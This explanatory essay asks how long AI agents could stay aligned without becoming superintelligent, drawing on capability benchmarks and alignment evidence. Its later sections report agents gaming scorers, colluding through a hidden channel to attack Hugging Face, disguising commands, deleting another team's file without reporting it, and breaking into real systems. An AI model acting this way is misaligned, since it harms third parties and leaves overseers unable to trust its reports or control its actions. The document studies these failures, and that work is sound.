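# How long could AI agents stay aligned but not superintelligent?

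## What does "aligned but not superintelligent" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. Agents now write software, run experiments and do much other skilled work, mostly as their users intend. They are not yet superintelligent, which would mean far exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The intermediate period is the time when AI agents do much skilled work and are aligned (roughly, they try to do what the people responsible for them intend) but are not superintelligent. Some people want this period to last because it might provide much of what they want from AI without a machine that nobody can control. Others think it could be over by the end of 2027. People disagree partly about technology and politics, and partly because nearly all of these terms have more than one common meaning.

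### Where the question comes from

The idea that such a period might be short is older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not arguing for delay.

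Taken literally, the argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it describes what happens after superintelligence arrives. But the argument depends on only one of the machine's skills, designing machines. It would also apply to an AI that beat people at AI research but was mediocre at law. So debates about the intermediate period keep coming back to AI research, and to whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

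In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares human-level machine intelligence to a station on a railway line. Superhuman intelligence is the next stop, a short way on, and the train might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". He doesn't estimate the train's speed in this comparison, and he notes in the same chapter that forecasters had been placing human-level AI about twenty years away since the 1940s. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) writes that if scientific progress continues, human-level machines are very likely, and superintelligence comes "shortly thereafter".

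*Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts blog essay written when GPT-4 was the newest large model, by contrast predicts a messy transition lasting years, if not decades. It argues that AI research involves a lot of routine work as well as creative leaps, and that even a brilliant researcher has to wait for expensive hardware to finish training a model.

### Agents and alignment

Agency is a matter of degree. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes a spectrum that starts with passive systems, which provide information and leave the action to the user. Agents take actions themselves, and they are more autonomous the less outside input or oversight they have. A person using a passive system can catch a bad answer before acting on it. An agent that runs code on a company's servers acts without that check, so its goals matter much more.

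An aligned system reliably tries to do what the people responsible for it intend, including when it is unwatched or under pressure. An agent that tries but makes an honest mistake is incompetent at that task, though it may still be fully aligned. People also use "aligned" in weaker and stronger senses, so two people who disagree about whether today's AI is aligned may mean different things by the word.

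In the weaker sense, an aligned agent behaves acceptably in ordinary use. It finishes the job, declines to help with crimes, and gives nobody reason to complain. This standard is attractive mainly because anyone can observe the behavior, but many different motives could produce it. Aguirre compares such an agent to an employee who follows every order but has no real commitment to the organization.

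Trying to do what the operator intends is different from behaving acceptably, and an AI can do the first while failing completely at the second. In an essay on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of an army. If the general invades a neighboring country because the dictator wanted it to, it has done something terrible but has not "gone rogue". It would go rogue if it refused to hand back the army when the dictator asked. For Carlsmith, an AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities or trying to escape from the computers it runs on.

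This leaves open whose intentions count. Aguirre contrasts an AI that obeys its user with a "sovereign" one that follows its own goals and constraints in the broad interest of humanity. Between them are systems that mostly obey but refuse to harm others or break the law. Intentions can also be vague. Carlsmith describes a company whose written rules accidentally imply that its AI should lie about its own safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. Nobody at the company considered this situation, so it is hard to say what they intended. Carlsmith replies that the dangerous cases are rarely this subtle. If the written rules implied that the AI should start killing people, the designers would reject that at once.

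In the stronger sense, an aligned system would keep to those intentions even if it became too powerful for anyone to stop. Ordinary use provides little evidence about this, because current agents work under some supervision and people can still switch them off. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their human researchers. This could be true even if today's agents mostly do as people intend. For the intermediate period, alignment has to hold at the power the agents actually have, including when nobody is watching, but the same training doesn't have to work on far more powerful systems.

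### A ladder of capability

"Not superintelligent" covers a very wide range. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides it into milestones, and the ones that matter most here are these:

| Level | What it takes to reach it |
| --- | --- |
| Today's agents | They do much skilled work, but companies still want human researchers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather keep it alone than keep the best human researchers without AI |
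| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | It far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these phrases by what an AI could do. An automated coder, which comes before the superhuman AI researcher, could replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff. It would still lack "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. Top-expert-dominating AI could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all those jobs at once, since there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies.

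For superintelligence the test is a gap. The AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. AI Futures Project spells out the measurement for research skill: imagine an unlimited supply of comparable human researchers, find the AI's percentile among them, and convert that into standard deviations from the median. In symbols, with *s* for standard deviations above the median, the condition is

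*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × *s*(best human).

If the best researcher were 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be 9 above it, a level that no human population of realistic size would produce. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it gives a number where most definitions use only "far" or "vastly".

In these definitions, "virtually all" matters as much as "far". AI abilities are uneven, as Aguirre points out, so a system can be far better than people at some things and well below them at others. An agent that outdid every living mathematician would not be superintelligent if it could not also do most other work, but it could still be dangerous. Carlsmith expects systems short of superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in several key domains, so some of the problems of superintelligence could appear early. It is also uncertain whether the levels will arrive in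 a neat sequence, because the AI Futures Project describes the link in its model between skill at AI research and skill at everything else as very rough.

### The hard case

Definitions of superintelligence differ most over whether to include top-expert-dominating AI. Aguirre calls roughly this level "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence) and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond it, but stresses that full AGI is already a high bar. No human has such breadth, though a large group of top experts would if their abilities could be combined. Second Thoughts uses "intermediate superintelligence" for nearly the same level, AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. A modest lead would not meet Carlsmith's definition, which requires AI to be "way better" than any expert at basically any task where such superiority is possible (unlike tic-tac-toe).

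Numbers and speed make top-expert-dominating AI even harder to classify. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes such AIs as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. No single one would far exceed the best human, but a hundred million of them together might do things no human institution could. Carlsmith asks whether companies and countries are already superintelligent, and answers "kinda". In 2000, before computers mastered the board game Go, neither Microsoft nor Brazil could have played it much better than its own best player. Copies of a top expert might hit the same limit on problems that need one better mind, but exceed it on problems that divide into parts. This is some reason, though not a decisive one, to keep top-expert-dominating AI inside the intermediate period, at its upper edge.

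The choice of definition greatly affects when the period ends. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If that level counts as superintelligence, their forecasts imply a serious chance that the period has about a year left. Requiring a wide margin over the best humans would extend the period, though it's unclear by how much. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's model, the step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stops accelerating until developers get more computing power.

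The start of the period also depends on what "aligned" means. If acceptable behavior in ordinary use is enough, the period has already begun. If agents must also follow their operators' intentions when nobody is looking, whether it has begun is an empirical question. If alignment requires a guarantee that would hold however powerful the agents became, the period might never begin, because superintelligence could arrive before anyone had that guarantee.

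Public usage has become looser. President Trump wants to rename AI in general, according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST, the US standards agency, has a web page called *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified in September 2026) that describes ordinary work on AI research, testing and guidelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may come as soon as next year. Readers need to know which level those experts mean before comparing that date with anyone else's. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* warns that definitions can affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced. For example, a treaty that banned "superintelligence" would permit a vast workforce of AIs that match top human experts under one definition and forbid it under another.

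### What "stable" could mean

Even if the definitions are settled, calling the intermediate period stable could mean that capability plateaus by default, with companies still trying to build stronger systems but making little further progress. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes such plateaus in its five scenarios for policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations' web version of the project bases the scenarios on two variables, one of which is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability.

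Or it could mean that people choose to keep capability where it is, even though they could build stronger systems. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Finally, "stable" could mean that the world avoids catastrophic war, catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control while the period lasts.

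Each of these can hold without the others. Research could stall with no agreement in place, and criminals or reckless governments could still get hold of existing agents. Governments could enforce a limit on capability that developers would otherwise exceed, and disaster could still happen below that limit. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the project's plan goes ahead, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The world could also get through the period safely with nothing limiting capability. For example, agents could improve for eighteen months without anything going badly wrong before superintelligence arrives. A shortage of computer chips is therefore evidence that capability may stop rising, but hardly any evidence that the world would be safe while it did.

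### Safety without superintelligence

Even a long and safe intermediate period would be only a partial success by Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment. Carlsmith starts from two goals. The first, safety, means avoiding a loss of control in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. The second, benefits, means access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have both, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely use those agents' main abilities. If people build such agents but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics, they have "handled" the problem. If they never build them, they have "avoided" it, which is what the world is doing now, "though perhaps, not for much longer".

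The intermediate period is a form of avoiding. When avoiding brings safety without the benefits of superintelligence, Carlsmith calls the result "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary. The lost benefits include cures for diseases, but also help with safety itself. Carlsmith cares most about "transition benefits", meaning superintelligent help with the arrival of advanced AI. This means help with making the next generation of systems safe, or finding out that nobody can, and with getting rival developers and governments to coordinate. A world that stops short of superintelligence has to manage those things without that help, and has to keep holding back for as long as the danger remains.

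How much people lose by forgoing superintelligence depends on what lesser agents can do. Carlsmith allows that people might get the main benefits by other routes, including fast AI agents that are only somewhat better than humans. Extra intelligence adds less where progress is limited by slow experiments or physical construction. Carlsmith also regards agents near human level as a key source of hope, because they might be good enough to radically improve AI safety.

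Solving the problem in Carlsmith's full sense would not guarantee lasting safety either. A developer could have safe, superintelligent help while a rogue AI was already operating elsewhere, or while less careful rivals held most of the power.

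## What can AI agents do now?

Many standard tests of AI have become too easy for the best models, so they no longer show how far those models are from superintelligence. One of them, SWE-bench, gives a model a real bug report and asks it to fix the code. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that scores rose from the low single digits to about as high as they can go in two years. People now often track agents by their time horizon instead, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's latest update, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They do noticeably worse when a task calls for judgment.

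### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. The older collection, as METR (2026) described it, combined three datasets meant to capture the skills that research or software engineering requires. Models then attempt the same tasks. They usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so for each model METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. If *t* is the human time for a task and *H* is the model's time horizon, the curve can be written as

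P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is exactly one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other level of reliability. For 80% success, (*t*/*H*)^*b* has to equal 1/4, so if *b* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon could then manage tasks of just under seven hours at 80% reliability.

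The hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, so an agent may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours. A ten-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent could take over ten hours of somebody's ordinary job, since most jobs contain plenty of work that is unlike METR's tasks.

The method assumes that multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it fails for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the assumption holds fairly well, which is reassuring for current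 models because their horizons are far above 30 minutes.

The human completion times are another weak point. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would probably be faster.

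### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's task collection had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for many of these were guesses. When a model passes nearly every task, the test can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the tasks require.

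METR published its answer to this problem on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added 36 harder tasks in 12 categories to 222 older ones, and separately tested models on reproducing 75 computer programs. These counts come from a Russian news report on the update, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026). The tests covered models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

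The main finding is that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, they would grow roughly tenfold, compared with a little over threefold under the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three eight-hour working days. Some press coverage gives a higher figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

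Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people, and the models usually matched or beat them on coding and optimization. METR often could not find any expert who could outdo the best models on these tasks, so the comparison can no longer measure the models' lead.

Optimization here means improving something that has a numerical score, such as the running time of a program. Anthropic runs one such test on every model it releases, giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain, because it depends on how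 much waste the starting code contained, but the comparison with people doing the same task is still striking. Progress on this sort of work has also helped people who use the models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

The new horizon figures are still rough, because specialists estimated the human time for 31 of the 36 added tasks rather than measuring it. Measuring would have been very expensive, since some of these tasks might take a person hundreds of hours. I would put more weight on the trend than on the 27-hour figure, because the doubling time is the part that held up when ErnestScribbler checked the earlier data.

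### Judgment without quick feedback

The update also included tasks that no program can grade. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the staff who rated the designs found none of them useful. Antipov reports that the models kept producing familiar tests with automatic scoring, even when the instructions specifically asked for something else.

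Staff rated the best recent designs, including those from Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have not yet produced anything METR wants to use. This improvement is hard to turn into a forecast because there are few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

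Models were also unreliable when they judged each other's designs. Their scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' when the work came from a weaker model, but were too high when it came from a model of similar or greater ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5 rated some of GPT-6 Astra's work about 0.2 points higher than the human expert did. This matters for any plan in which AI checks the work of other AI, because people would most want help when the work comes from a model at least as capable as the one checking it.

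In another task, models scored critiques of philosophical arguments. The best models did better than METR's estimate for experts with five minutes to think, but no public model reached the level of experts with 15 minutes. News summaries mostly reported that the models fell short of people, which makes the gap sound much larger than it was. Still, people often spend far more than 15 minutes on serious intellectual work.

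These weaknesses have a common explanation. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts. This works well when a computer can run the code or check the proof within seconds. It may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right, and even then people may disagree about how good it was, so such choices provide a much poorer training signal. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

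An AI agent's success at a task can depend more on feedback than on how creative the task looks. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and built the scoring system, so the agents always had a number to improve. The winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

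### A test of research judgment

Anthropic tried to measure judgment more directly, using its researchers' work. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before the work got back on track. Anthropic then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

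In 129 such moments, Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. The difference is about 17 moments, which is real but modest evidence for a claim about research ability in general.

Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice had turned out badly, so a score above 50% does not mean that a model has better judgment than a researcher. The scores can still be used to compare models, since all of them faced the same moments.

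To check the judge, Anthropic ran the test on another 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the judge had favored anything written by an AI, the suggestions would have won much more often. The judge could still have a milder bias, particularly since METR found that models overrate other models' work.

The results differ because of how Anthropic chose the moments. The first set makes the human competitor look worse than usual, and the second makes it look better. Ordinary research mixes both kinds of moment. Suppose, very roughly, that every decision belonged to one of these two groups and that the model won 64% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. It would then win more than half of all decisions only if at least 68% of them were detours, and good researchers probably don't go wrong that often. The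 results therefore suggest that a model could be useful as a second opinion when a project is going badly, but that letting it make every decision would make the research worse.

### Ordinary work

Researchers' real tasks are messier than tests, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original collection. The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks this gap is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used internal data that OpenAI and Google had published to estimate the horizon on real work at 80% success. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June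 and October than the extrapolations implied.

Nine minutes and 27 hours are not directly comparable, because one is for 80% success and the other for 50%. The curve above suggests that this difference explains a factor of about four if *b* is near 1, and Naam avoids the problem by comparing only 80% figures. A bigger weakness is that Naam inferred these models' horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's measurements. Some of the tasks that employees assigned may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The data leave out Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind.

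Anthropic's published results look better. On the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave Claude, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This success rate differs from a time horizon because engineers choose which tasks to hand over, and nobody fixed the length of the tasks. It shows that agents do a lot of real work successfully, but I don't think it refutes Naam's main point that performance on tidy tasks overstates performance on untidy ones. The size of that overstatement remains uncertain, and anyone who uses time horizons to predict when AI could replace researchers needs to allow for it.

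### Uneven performance

Agents now do some jobs at a scale that people could hardly match. In the first weeks of a security effort called Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic. Patching them is now the slow part of the defenders' work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

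Programming and mathematics suit current AI partly because failed attempts do little harm. If an agent has a 20% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, it has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct proof in ten tries, and an automatic checker can identify that proof. There is no such checker for research proposals, so if the agent writes ten, somebody has to decide which one is good. An agent that is usually wrong can therefore be superhuman at proving theorems but of little use for planning research.

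Long jobs cause a different problem because small errors accumulate. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would complete a 50-step job correctly only 36% of the time. Real agents do catch many of their own errors, especially in code, where a mistake often makes a program fail visibly, but a poor choice of direction doesn't cause a visible failure.

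### What "not superintelligent" means for an uneven system

Current agents aren't superintelligent. They can't yet design an evaluation that METR wants to use, and they overrate the work of models as good as themselves. But superintelligence has to cover virtually all cognitive tasks, so an agent could become increasingly superhuman at programming and still not count as superintelligent for years because of a few persistent weaknesses.

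So it matters which weaknesses remain. Physical clumsiness would hardly count, because the definition covers cognitive tasks and the AI Futures Project's test for top-expert-dominating AI involves only remote jobs. An inability to write good novels would count, but it wouldn't slow down an agent doing AI research. Poor judgment about what to try next is much harder to work around. It is a large part of why companies still want human researchers and why today's agents fall short of the superhuman AI researcher level.

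If agents became good at choosing research directions, they could take over most of the work of building a superintelligent successor while still doing badly at many other tasks. AI's many remaining weaknesses are therefore weak evidence that the intermediate period will last.

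## Are current agents aligned?

The best public agents are aligned in the weaker sense that they mostly behave acceptably in ordinary use. The intermediate period requires agents to follow people's intentions under pressure and when nobody is watching, and these agents don't do that reliably. Some agents knowingly break the rules to get a passing score when given a very hard or impossible task, and in July 2026 this led hundreds of OpenAI's agents to attack another company. Nobody has a good way to find out whether an agent is aligned in the stronger sense that it would stay aligned once people could no longer stop it.

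### Training and testing

Reinforcement learning makes agents good at programming, but it can also teach them to cheat. If a model finds a trick that fools the scoring program, training makes the model use it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic research from August showed that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

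Developers try to counter this with more training. Anthropic repairs or removes training tasks that reward misbehavior, and adds tasks meant to improve alignment. When it added more of these alignment tasks, its models became less likely to twist evidence in their own favor on a test it had kept out of training.

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it and publishes the results in a system card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's card for its newest models. Much of the card concerns biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement and the strength of the safeguards, rather than what the models are trying to do. Anthropic's cards have reported some clear misconduct. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used its low-level access to a computer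 to search for users' credentials.

Tests like these only catch problems in situations that somebody thought to try. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Its testing therefore did not reveal how badly the models would behave in the break-ins it disclosed in 2026. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

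Most public evidence about alignment still comes from the developers, who have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a partial remedy in October. A team from METR is getting access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures, independently of the developers, how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, as InternetUA reports, while Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Whether current agents cheat therefore depends heavily on which company developed them.

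In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

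The exact ranking of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate on these tasks could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the best models and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even a 0.8% rate of cheating produces many cases when companies run agents in large numbers. At that rate, Astra would cheat in 8,000 of a million runs.

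This calculation assumes the million runs resemble Gray Swan's scenarios, and they may not. Gray Swan calls its tasks ordinary, but a scenario can reveal cheating only if it offers a way to cheat, and many everyday jobs don't. Suppose one job in a hundred offers a tempting shortcut, and Astra cheats on 0.8% of those jobs and never on the rest. A million jobs would then include 80 cheats instead of 8,000.

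The real rate could also be higher than the published one. Gray Swan averages over its 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would then see cheating in 20% of its runs.

Experiments confirm that an agent's setting strongly affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. The agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable, and they could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated. When it showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In larger networks, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating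 neighbor and 2% for the others. Testing agents alone could therefore badly underestimate how much the same models would cheat in a team.

Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121, about 3%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The most common label was "overeagerness", and only 6% involved reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. If there were a million runs, the severe reports would amount to about one in 8,000 runs; if there were a billion, about one in eight million.

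Overall, this evidence supports the claim that the better agents are aligned in the weaker sense. But users can only complain about misbehavior they notice, and when an agent cheats to pass a test, its user just sees that the test passed. This is the main reason acceptable behavior in ordinary use is not enough.

### Breaking rules knowingly

Some agents break rules they have clearly understood, so honest mistakes can't explain all of their misbehavior. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for this in its tests of hacking ability. It counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cases, and the monitor may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher than reported.

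All five models in the tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway, while Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself that it treated as acceptable. When the testers later asked the models about what they had done, the models said it was wrong less than half the time.

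These were hacking tests, where the job is to get around restrictions, so the models may take rules less seriously there than in an office. Still, an aligned agent would have respected the testers' own restrictions. These agents knew what the testers wanted and did something else, so they were not aligned in the sense the intermediate period requires.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious known incident, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve secret data. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be used to retrieve the data.

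*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent found credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious upload that made the company's server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using this method to take data and look for deeper access.

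The agents were trying to pass the test. They quickly worked out how to generate the secret data without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI apparently hadn't included a transcript check, so their original cheat would have succeeded.

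Another cause, according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Reece, 2026), is that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer.

A mistaken belief shaped the agents' plan, but it doesn't excuse the attack, because they recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Recklessness explains more than the mistaken belief does, but it leaves out that cheating was itself the agents' goal. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could do the tasks, while the agents had the narrow but bad aim of getting a passing score whether or not they could do them.

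The investigators found less evidence of anything worse. The agents developed a way to pretend to run one command while running another, and they used it in about 7% of the transcripts. But these were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. At least one agent refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious.

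The agents had to some extent gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense, because they sought credentials and access that OpenAI never meant them to have. They did so mostly to pass a test, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the break-in.

The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators write that the report notes any important omission. The findings are therefore good evidence about the attack, but they don't show how common this behavior is among OpenAI's agents.

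### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's incidents also happened during hacking exercises, but each agent acted alone. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it could reach the real internet.

| Model | What it did | What it appeared to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | It was in a simulation |
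| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, then stopped | It was on a replica of the entire internet, until it realized that it wasn't |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated this case in depth |

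Anthropic now blames these incidents on two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Taken at face value, the incidents look like the result of mistaken beliefs, and in July Anthropic said that the first three were closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgment in September and now thinks it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

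The evidence of biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Other copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when Anthropic showed them single pieces of the same evidence without the history of the task. Anthropic also reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, clearer evidence should have changed the model's behavior more.

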